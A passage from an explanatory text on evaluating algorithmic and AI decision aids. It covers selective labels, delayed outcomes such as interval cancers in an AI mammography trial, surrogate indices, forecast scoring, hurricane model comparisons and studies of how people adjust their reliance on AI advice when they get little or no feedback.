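In the example of 200 coma patients, 20% of the low-scoring group would have recovered with treatment. Suppose the model had estimated their chance of recovery at 10%. After doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 patients in that group, none recovers, and retraining the model on their records lowers its estimate from 10% to about zero. Retraining may also lower the estimates for patients with similar signs who had scored just above the cutoff for withdrawing treatment. If doctors then withdraw treatment from those patients too, the next set of records will contain even fewer recoveries.

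Effective warnings can lead to a different cycle. If doctors save most of the patients whom a model flags, the warning signs will look fairly harmless in the new records. A model retrained on those records may stop flagging such patients, who would then miss the extra care that had kept them safe. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a similar example from a 2007 paper by Bushway and Smith. If judges send all young offenders to a programme that greatly reduces reoffending, the records may show no link between youth and risk. A model trained on those records would give a court no reason to keep sending young people to the programme.

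Retraining can also fail when predictions have no effect on how people behave. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far as possible from the one that complete records would produce. In their example, every loan applicant would repay, and nine in ten are of one type. The model is too simple to raise its estimate for the rarer type without lowering it for the common type. With complete records, it would treat the types equally. But once it favours the rarer type even slightly, the lender approves only those applicants, and all of them repay. Retraining on their records pushes the model to favour them as strongly as it can, while the lender keeps refusing the 90% who would also have repaid.

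Their proposed remedy resembles the bounds for evaluating algorithms. The lender sets upper and lower limits on the chance that each refused applicant would have repaid, and trains the model to do well under the least favourable values within those limits. In simulated lending, the results were close to those of retraining with every outcome known. The theoretical guarantee is stronger when the limits are narrower and the lender refuses fewer people. Lenders can narrow the limits using the outcomes of similar applicants they approved in the past, if they can also bound how much repayment has changed since then.

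## When the outcome takes years to appear

Delay causes problems even when everyone agrees on what counts as the outcome and someone eventually records it. A lender that approved every applicant for a five-year loan would observe every outcome, but it would still wait years to learn who repaid.

### What changes during the wait

Evaluators lose track of some people during a long follow-up. Suppose a clinic uses a model to advise 1,000 patients and wants to know how many have a stroke within five years. By then the clinic has lost contact with 200 who moved away, and 40 of the other 800 have had strokes. The rate among the patients it can trace is 5%, but the rate among all 1,000 could be from 4%, if none of the missing patients had a stroke, to 24%, if all of them did.

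Other events also affect the outcome. A recession in the second year of a loan can cause defaults among borrowers who would otherwise have repaid, and a lender that had just introduced a model might wrongly blame the model. Randomly assigning some loan officers to work without the model would solve that problem, because the recession would affect both groups of borrowers. But the longer the wait, the more defaults come from events that no model could have foreseen, and the harder it is to detect any effect of the advice.

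By the time a lender sees the results of its loans, it may have different applicants and a different model. If a county replaces its child-protection model every January and judges each version by what happens to children over the following two years, it will replace each version before the results are complete.

| Version | In use | Two-year outcomes arrive | Version in use once they are complete |
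|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | During 2023 | 4 |
| 2 | 2022 | During 2024 | 5 |
| 3 | 2023 | During 2025 | 6 |

The earliest outcomes for version 1 arrive in January 2023, when version 3 takes over. The county therefore always assesses a model after replacing it. The results are still useful if the new version resembles the old one, but the county has to assume that it does. To learn about a model while using it, the county would have to keep each version for more than two years. The delay also gives call workers little chance to learn from their own decisions.

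### Why breast screening requires a wait

When a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram, further tests soon show whether the woman has cancer. When the radiologist sees nothing, nobody does a biopsy, and a missed cancer may come to light only when the woman develops symptoms. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Researchers need to count them to calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

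sensitivity = cancers detected at screening ÷ (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

The first number is available soon after screening, but the second takes about two years. Counting only the cancers found at screening would give every programme a sensitivity of 100%.

Researchers can avoid the wait by running a new tool on old images. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested a commercial system on 257,671 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer and which had remained free of it for 24 months. By this standard, the first radiologist to read each image had a sensitivity of 63.7%. Such a study can show which images the AI would have flagged, but researchers have to give radiologists the tool and then wait to find out how they respond to the flags.

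### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomized trial in Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

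The results came out in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a first safety analysis of 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the figures were 6.4 and 5.0 once all the women were included, and that radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do. The results on interval cancers followed in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined.

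| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support increased interval cancers by 20% or more, and they narrowly ruled that out. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but the researchers reported this comparison only descriptively.

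By then the tool had changed. The trial used version 1.7 of the software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The trial's finding on interval cancers may therefore apply to the newer version too, although no randomized trial has shown this.

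### Deaths and harmless cancers

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Finding one exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment, but it also raises both the detection rate and sensitivity. Most of the trial's gain in sensitivity would have occurred even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. If the AI group had still had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, but had the other group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 6.4 ÷ 8.16, or 78.4%.

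Random assignment should have made the underlying number of cancers about equal in the two groups. But doctors diagnosed about 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other, counting cancers found at screening and in the interval afterwards. AI may have brought forward diagnoses that the other women will receive later. If so, and if both groups are screened the same way from now on, later rounds should find more cancers in the group without AI until the totals are level. If the extra cancers were harmless, the gap will remain, but it will take years to see whether it does.

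*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, suggests that finding the additional cancers was a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable evidence, since the purpose of screening is to find dangerous cancers early. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have troubled an elderly woman may look the same. Because doctors treat these tumours, they can't tell the two kinds apart by waiting to see which ones cause harm.

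The published results also do not show whether AI support reduced deaths from breast cancer. These deaths are much rarer than diagnoses and can occur many years later, so a reliable comparison would need much longer follow-up and perhaps a larger trial. Until then, researchers can only infer the effect on deaths from the cancers diagnosed.

### Early measurements and the surrogate index

An intermediate outcome, or surrogate, is an early measurement that researchers use to estimate a later outcome. Cancer researchers use tumour size to estimate survival, for example, and education researchers use test scores to estimate earnings. The simplest method is to assume that an early effect will last. Technology companies sometimes do this, using the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. *Evaluating for the long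 term* (2026) calls a short-run effect used this way an "autosurrogate".

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements instead. They need a new experiment with early measurements, and older records that contain both the early measurements and the later outcome. The method has three steps:

1. Use the older records to estimate how the later outcome depends on the early measurements and on people's background characteristics.
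2. Use that relationship to predict the later outcome for everyone in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures. The link between the early measurements and the later outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the older records. And the treatment must affect the later outcome only through the early measurements. If so, among people with the same background and early measurements, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help predict the later outcome.

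Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of data. They pretended not to know the long-term results in Riverside, where 4,405 welfare recipients had been eligible for the programme and 1,040 had not. They used records from three other places to link early employment to later employment. The programme had in fact raised Riverside's average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

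| Data available | Average effect so far | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

At 18 months, a forecast that assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the programme's benefit by almost double, because the gains later faded. The surrogate index was nearly right. But the researchers knew that 18 months was enough, and three months far too little, only because they had the full nine years of results to compare against. The test was also somewhat easier than it looks, since the nine-year average included the first 18 months. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of early measurements that have worked for particular kinds of programme, so that later evaluations don't have to wait as long.

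Companies can check the method more often because they run many experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the method's estimates at Netflix with results measured after two months. When the index indicated a significant benefit, the two-month result agreed 79% of the time. The index detected 65% of the benefits that appeared at two months. A company testing many small changes can tolerate such errors, but a hospital deciding on one treatment might not. Two months is also a short wait by medical standards.

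### When the early measurement misleads

Suppose a model advises doctors on treating high blood pressure, and the hospital wants to know its effect on serious heart trouble over five years. In older records, 10% of patients with controlled blood pressure had heart trouble, compared with 20% of the others. After six months, blood pressure is under control in 70% of patients whose doctors used the model and 50% of the rest. The surrogate index predicts:

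with the model: 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 13%

without the model: 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 20% = 15%

The model seems to prevent two cases of heart trouble per 100 patients. But suppose it often recommends a drug that also disturbs the heart's rhythm, which adds three percentage points to the risk at either level of blood pressure. The true rate with the model is then:

0.70 × 13% + 0.30 × 23% = 16%

The model actually causes one extra case per 100 patients. The condition has failed because the advice affects the heart in a way that blood pressure does not capture. The six-month blood pressure data would not reveal this, however many patients the hospital enrolled. Measuring heart rhythm as well would help, and Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measurements for this reason. They give the example of an advertisement designed only to attract clicks. In older data, people who clicked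 on informative advertisements often went on to buy the product, so a clickbait advertisement would look effective. Adding the time people spent on the website would reveal some of the difference between the two kinds of advertisement.

The number of cancers detected could mislead a screening programme in the same way. If the extra cancers found with AI support were mostly harmless, the detection rate would rise without any fall in deaths. Interval cancers are a better early measure because they exclude harmless cancers that only screening would find, but they are still a proxy for deaths.

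The index can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early measurement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause may influence both the early measurement and the later outcome. For instance, patients with supportive families may attend more appointments and also stay healthier for other reasons. Older records would then exaggerate the benefit of attendance, and the index would overstate the benefit of a tool that sent appointment reminders. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for data with hidden causes, but it requires further assumptions.

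### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some questions, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, have no useful early measurement. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose scoring such forecasts against other people's forecasts. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closest predictions earn the largest prizes.

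A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has a reason to do the same, but the incentive depends on that expectation. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths. They could each do serious modelling and answer 500 million, but they would also win if all three answered 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work at all. These low-effort solutions are ruled out if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and if they all expect hard work to lead to the same answer.

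The researchers first tested the method on questions whose answers would be known within weeks. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win a bonus for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of an expert panel, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the group rewarded for matching the panel was about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes participants considered possible, the panel group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. The method can therefore motivate careful forecasting, at least when the forecasts look only a few weeks ahead and the panel is known to be skilled.

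In the second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams worked separately in the summer of 2020 and ranked the policies' effects on deaths that year in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths assuming no sudden change in policy, which made it possible to check part of their work.

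| Year | Median forecast of deaths | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

The 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters had considered plausible, but the 2021 forecast was far too low. The ranking of policies could still be right, since a team could misjudge the size of the pandemic and still know which measures would help most. But the errors show why agreement between groups cannot establish accuracy. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they could easily make the same mistake. A forecaster who noticed the mistake would lose money by correcting it if the other team was unlikely to notice it too. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, although they said the differences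 were small.

If an organisation scored a model's long-range advice by how closely it matched an expert panel's forecasts, the model could get credit for errors it shared with the panel, as it could with expert labels.

Choosing forecasters with good records on short-term questions is of limited help with long-term ones. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 169 experts and skilled forecasters made predictions about both the near and the distant future. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on these was almost unrelated to what people believed about the risks by 2100. The accurate forecasters may still be right about 2100, but their records give no reason to favour the optimists or the pessimists. Both the experts and the skilled forecasters also underestimated AI progress. On average,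 the skilled forecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four mathematics and language tests, and the experts gave 24.6%.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters make consequential decisions and still get feedback nearly as good as a laboratory's. The United States National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead, and the forecast doesn't affect where the storm goes. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the center measures the distance between each predicted position and the "best track", its analysts' reconstruction of the storm's path. The analysts smooth out brief wobbles, so the best track can be five or ten miles from where the storm was. This matters little except for the shortest forecasts, since the average official error in the Atlantic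 in 2025 was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days.

The center began using AI models in its daily work in 2025, and its forecasters could consult Google DeepMind's model, among others. The official forecast is therefore a human decision made with algorithmic advice, and the center can compare it with the advice alone, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. The important distinction is between kinds of feedback, because a laboratory study of bail or child protection can lack the prompt, undisputed outcomes, unaffected by decisions, that a workplace can have.

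| Season | Storm's path | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead | Similar; official forecasts better at 12 and 96 hours |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from two to five days ahead | Official forecasts among the best at every range |
| 2026 to September 6, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind better by up to 30% at five days | Similar |

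The 2025 results come from Cangialosi and colleagues and exclude the season's first few storms, for which DeepMind's model was not yet available. The 2026 results come from an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). They depend largely on Pacific storms. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the Atlantic had no hurricane until October 7, a month after the comparison ended.

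Quick feedback also exposes bad advice while there is still time to correct it. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths very well but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). By August 2026 its developers had introduced a correction, which cut the error in strength to about a third of its original size in their tests on the 2025 storms. The correction did not yet cover the sets of AI forecasts that professionals mostly rely on. Individual storms can provide evidence even faster. Hurricane Isaias reached Florida on October 9, 2026, and a week later *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) discussed how the competing models had performed.

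Even in hurricane forecasting, the feedback covers only part of what forecasters care about. The center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a path that jumps every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a smaller average error than the official forecast, but its predictions jumped around, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. The storm's path also can't show how many lives a warning saved, because nobody sees what would have happened to the people who left if they had stayed.

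## How people adjust their reliance without feedback

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right to depart from a model's advice, but a call worker who overrides a child-protection score may never find out. The worker still has to decide how much weight to give the next score. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied what people base this decision on when they get no feedback, mostly by comparing participants who are told the right answers with participants who are not.

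### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on how people react when an algorithm errs. Participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a human, both or neither. In several experiments, the task was to predict from business students' applications how well they would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's later forecasts or on the human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

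This effect requires visible errors. Participants could tell that a forecast was wrong only because the experimenters showed them the true result. A worker who never learns how cases turned out can't develop the aversion that comes from watching an algorithm fail, but may distrust algorithms for other reasons. A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), cites studies in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to an algorithm's.

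The algorithms in those experiments were simple statistical models, so the results no longer apply to current AI. Recent research suggests that people are more likely to trust an AI assistant too much when nobody corrects its mistakes.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with the same basic design. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and facts, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth would be smoother if they were the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was usually an AI model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively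 as possible.

The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time, and an unhelpful one never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

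| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Adviser | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | AI, in conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | AI, in conversation | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | AI, in conversation | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | AI, in conversation | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | Yes | AI, one-line hint | 25% | – | 6% |
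| 3 | No | AI, one-line hint | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 online participants) | Yes | AI, in conversation | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Yes | Another participant | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are best compared within an experiment, because the fifth question differed between experiments. In the first two, participants had been close to guessing on that question, so about 40% of people in the first experiment would have switched by chance. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence.

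The four figures quoted in the paper's summary come from the conversations in the third experiment, the only one to assign feedback at random. With feedback, participants followed the helpful AI far more often than the unhelpful one (67% against 21%). Without it, they followed the unhelpful AI slightly more often (48% against 38%), but the gap is not statistically reliable (p = 0.35). The two groups without feedback had only 97 people between them, too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The finding that feedback changed the effect of the AI's track record is reliable. The second experiment's results are consistent with it, since participants without feedback followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times.

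Schemmer and colleagues' scoring system also counts all four figures as over-reliance, because every participant started with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one. Relative self-reliance was 79% among people who had learned that their adviser was bad and 33% among those who had learned that theirs was good. The second group got the worst score even though they had drawn a sensible conclusion from accurate feedback, because their adviser made its first mistake on the scored question.

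### How trust changes over several conversations

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when people see errors. The first two experiments fit this conclusion well. Participants followed the unhelpful AI 61% of the time with feedback and 89% without it, but followed the helpful AI about equally often either way. In the third experiment, however, participants also relied on the helpful AI more with feedback (67%) than without it (38%). People may accept an unknown adviser's advice when they are unsure, but want evidence of a good record before they give up an answer they feel certain about.

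Participants without feedback noticed some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, they switched 81% of the time if it argued for the truth and 48% if it argued for a falsehood. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful AI as being wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they followed both equally on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep a particular answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

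Feedback did not always help either. In the fourth experiment, human advisers with a perfect record were hardly more persuasive than those with a mixed one. The researchers had told these advisers which answer to defend, and many defended correct answers with bad explanations. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Learning that such an adviser had been right would not necessarily be a reason to trust their next argument.

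The participants had no financial reason to be accurate, and each had only five conversations. Few real assistants are wrong every time, and the experiments don't show how often people would follow one that makes occasional mistakes. They do show that, without feedback, people can use an assistant repeatedly and still be unable to distinguish one that is always right from one that is always wrong.

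This contrasts with earlier research on human advisers, in which people sometimes learned who was reliable without being told. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants estimated the dates of historical events. Someone who doesn't know when the United States adopted its constitution may still know that 1450 is absurd, and trust an adviser who suggests it less. A wrong answer to a two-choice question rarely looks absurd, particularly when a fluent AI explains it. Jones and colleagues also had both the helpful and the unhelpful AI agree with the participant on two of the first four questions, so participants couldn't judge an adviser by how often it agreed with them.

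### Judging a model by how often it agrees

When people can compare a model's predictions with their own judgments, they use the agreement between them to decide how much to rely on the model. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) had 301 online participants predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Participants never learned whether any prediction was right. The first 20 questions were ones most people answer confidently. The model's predictions matched the usual answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions, depending on the group, but its accuracy was 70% in every group.

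The last ten questions were ones people tend to be unsure about, and the model now made the same predictions for everyone. Participants who had seen the most agreement on the early questions followed the model significantly more than those who had seen the least. They also rated it as more accurate and reliable. Early agreement increased reliance on the model whether its advice was right or wrong.

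In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants before the last ten questions how accurate the model had been on the first 20, either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended on that accuracy, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. Participants who had often disagreed with the 80% model relied on it slightly more than those who had mostly agreed with it, but the difference wasn't significant. Learning that a model they had disagreed with was usually right may have made them doubt themselves.

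Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, expected to find people using agreement in the same way, but mostly did not. Their 493 participants predicted whether police would re-arrest defendants within three years. The researchers had trained two models of similar accuracy that disagreed about certain difficult cases. In the first phase, which used ten of these cases, the computer showed one model's prediction or the other's so that the advice matched the participant's own prediction once, five times or nine times. In half of the conditions, participants also received outcome feedback during this phase.

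Agreement with the model had little effect on how much participants relied on it in the next 15 cases. Without feedback, going from one match to five raised by nine percentage points the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the model's answer. This result was borderline, and nine matches did not raise the share further. Feedback reduced reliance. In the group with the least agreement, final predictions matched the model's 76% of the time without feedback and 66% with it.

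Agreement with the advice made people more confident in their own predictions, but only when they received no feedback. When the advice matched their predictions five times instead of once, their confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Nine matches added a further 0.17 points, an increase of borderline statistical significance. The added confidence was unearned, because the computer had selected the advice to produce the agreement.

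| | Lu and Yin, first experiment | Fogliato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used to vary agreement | 20 that people answer with confidence | 10 on which people are unsure |
| Levels of agreement | 40%, 70% and 100% | 10%, 50% and 90% |
| Form of the advice | Yes or no | A probability, plus yes or no |
| What participants knew about the model's quality | Nothing | That its probabilities were well calibrated |
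| Effect of agreement on reliance | Clear increase | Little effect |

If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of re-arrest are re-arrested. Participants who know that a model is well calibrated have less need to judge it by how often it agrees with them, as do participants who know its accuracy, like those in Lu and Yin's second experiment. They can also tell from the probability whether a prediction is a close call. The studies differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but simple arithmetic shows why the choice of cases should matter.

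### When agreement is informative

Suppose a person is right in a share *h* of yes-or-no cases, a model is right in a share *m*, and their errors are independent. The earlier formula for accuracy measured against faulty labels then gives how often they agree:

agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

People who judge a model by how often its answers match their own are treating those answers as correct. The more often they are wrong, the less they can learn about the model's accuracy from the comparison.

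| Person's accuracy | Agreement with a model that is 90% accurate | Agreement with a model that is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 75% | 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who is nearly always right can tell the good model from the bad one after a few dozen cases by seeing how often each agrees with their own answers. This doesn't work for someone who is guessing, because both models will match the guesses equally often. Participants in the study by Fogliato and colleagues were right in only 45% of the difficult cases, so they had good reason not to judge the model by agreement on those cases.

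Confidence is a useful guide only if confident answers are usually right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that tend to mislead people, so the figure would be lower for most everyday questions. But without feedback, people can't easily tell whether a question is one of the misleading ones.

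### Shared errors

Agreement is much less useful when the person and the model make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin's first experiment is a clear example because of how they kept the models' accuracy equal. Most people got 14 of the 20 early questions right and six wrong.

| Model | Right where most people are right (14 questions) | Right where most people are wrong (6 questions) | Agreement with the usual answer | Accuracy |
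|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 14 | 0 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 6 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Participants trusted the high-agreement model more, even though it repeated all six common mistakes and so could not have corrected someone who gave the usual answers. The low-agreement model was right on all six. A person who gave the usual answers and knew exactly when to switch to the model's advice could have scored 20 out of 20 with the low-agreement model, but only 14 with the high-agreement one. Knowing when to switch is hard, though, because the low-agreement model also gave wrong advice on six questions that most people had right.

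In the workplace, a model trained on experts' labels may make the same errors as the people it advises. A radiologist with the same training as the labellers would agree with the model on most scans, but could not tell from this agreement whether both were right.

Even when people receive feedback, they may prefer advice that resembles their own judgment. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) compared decision aids of equal accuracy in an experiment with 596 people. One kind of aid erred on the questions people find hardest, and another on those they find easiest. Participants saw the correct answers for the first 25 questions but not for the next 25. Over the whole experiment, they accepted 43% of the advice that contradicted them from aids with human-like errors and 26% from aids that erred on the easiest questions.

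Part of this difference was sensible, because bad advice is easier to recognise on an easy question. The researchers' statistical estimates imply that when wrong advice contradicted participants, they accepted it about 34% of the time from the human-like aids and 12% from the aids with opposite errors. But they also accepted less of the right advice from the aids with opposite errors, about 36% compared with 47% from the human-like aids. The aids with opposite errors still improved accuracy slightly more, because they contradicted people more often and so had more chances to correct them.

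These three studies predate 2025 and used simple or simulated models. The arithmetic of agreement applies to any adviser, but a current AI system that can explain its advice may persuade people when a yes or no alone would not.

### Feedback on only one kind of decision

Many workers receive feedback on only some of their decisions. A lender that sees repayments only for approved loans faces a statistical problem, and its loan officers face a related problem in learning from experience. In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) argued that such partial feedback can make people confident in judgments that have little or no value.

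Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and 70 of them would do the work well. A manager who believes she has a gift for spotting talent chooses no better than chance.

| Manager's decision | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hires 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Rejects 50 | 35 | 15 |

The manager sees that 70% of the people hired turn out well and may take this as proof of good judgment. The rejected applicants were just as good, but nobody observes this. The success rate among hires depends partly on how many suitable people apply. If 90 of the 100 applicants had been suitable, 90% of the same manager's hires would have turned out well.

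Einhorn and Hogarth also pointed out that a decision can be self-fulfilling. New employees may receive training and encouragement because they were hired. If this turns ten of the 15 poor choices among a manager's 50 hires into good workers, the manager's apparent success rate rises from 70% to 90% without any improvement in judgment.

One-sided feedback is especially unhelpful for learning when to override advice. Suppose a manager rejects 20 applicants whom an algorithm recommended, and 16 of them would have done well. The manager never sees these mistakes. If the manager hires 20 people against the algorithm's advice and 12 do badly, the manager sees all 12 failures. Over time the manager may become more reluctant to hire against advice, while remaining just as willing to reject people whom the algorithm recommends.

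Later experiments found similar patterns in learning. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had people play a game in which some beans gave them energy and others took it away. Players could find out what a bean did only by eating it. They learned to recognise the harmful beans better than the good ones, because a player who avoided a good bean never found out it was good. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin and colleagues found evidence that people fill in missing outcomes with what they expected to happen. A manager who does this will remember rejected applicants as unsuitable, so each rejection will seem to confirm the manager's judgment.

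### Feedback that arrives late

Even when every case eventually has an outcome, it may come after so many decisions that people can't tell which one caused it, and the delay makes it harder to know which advice was at fault. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, so the final score could reflect up to 14 recommendations.

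Each participant played six games. After a bad result, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game. But the timing of attacks had a fairly small effect on scores. Players tended to do better when they sent defenders late and gradually, whereas the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and therefore the wrong adviser.

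That explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The researchers analysed only 26 people, which gives at most 130 pairs of consecutive games, and pairs from the same player are not independent. The games also varied in difficulty, so a player who changed strategy after a hard game may have been responding to the next game rather than to the last score. Some players did change their defence after bad games, including many who had been sending defenders immediately and in groups.

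The study also did not compare early feedback with late feedback. Players saw a running score during each game and the final result at the end, so the delay was short and partial. The researchers inferred blame from how people played and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players described each adviser's mistakes. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games but did not prove that it was best. The study therefore shows that, after a loss, some players changed something that mattered little. A larger experiment that randomly assigned players to immediate or delayed feedback could test whether delay was the reason.

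The problem could well be worse at work. A call worker who learns of a child's injury 18 months after a call has handled many other calls in between. The injury may reflect the score, the worker's own judgment, a supervisor's decision or something that happened to the family later, and the worker has only one outcome to judge from.

### When experience teaches people to override

Organisations often rely on experienced staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Whether this is reasonable depends on what those staff have been able to learn from their experience. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains regular signs of what will happen and the expert has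 had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

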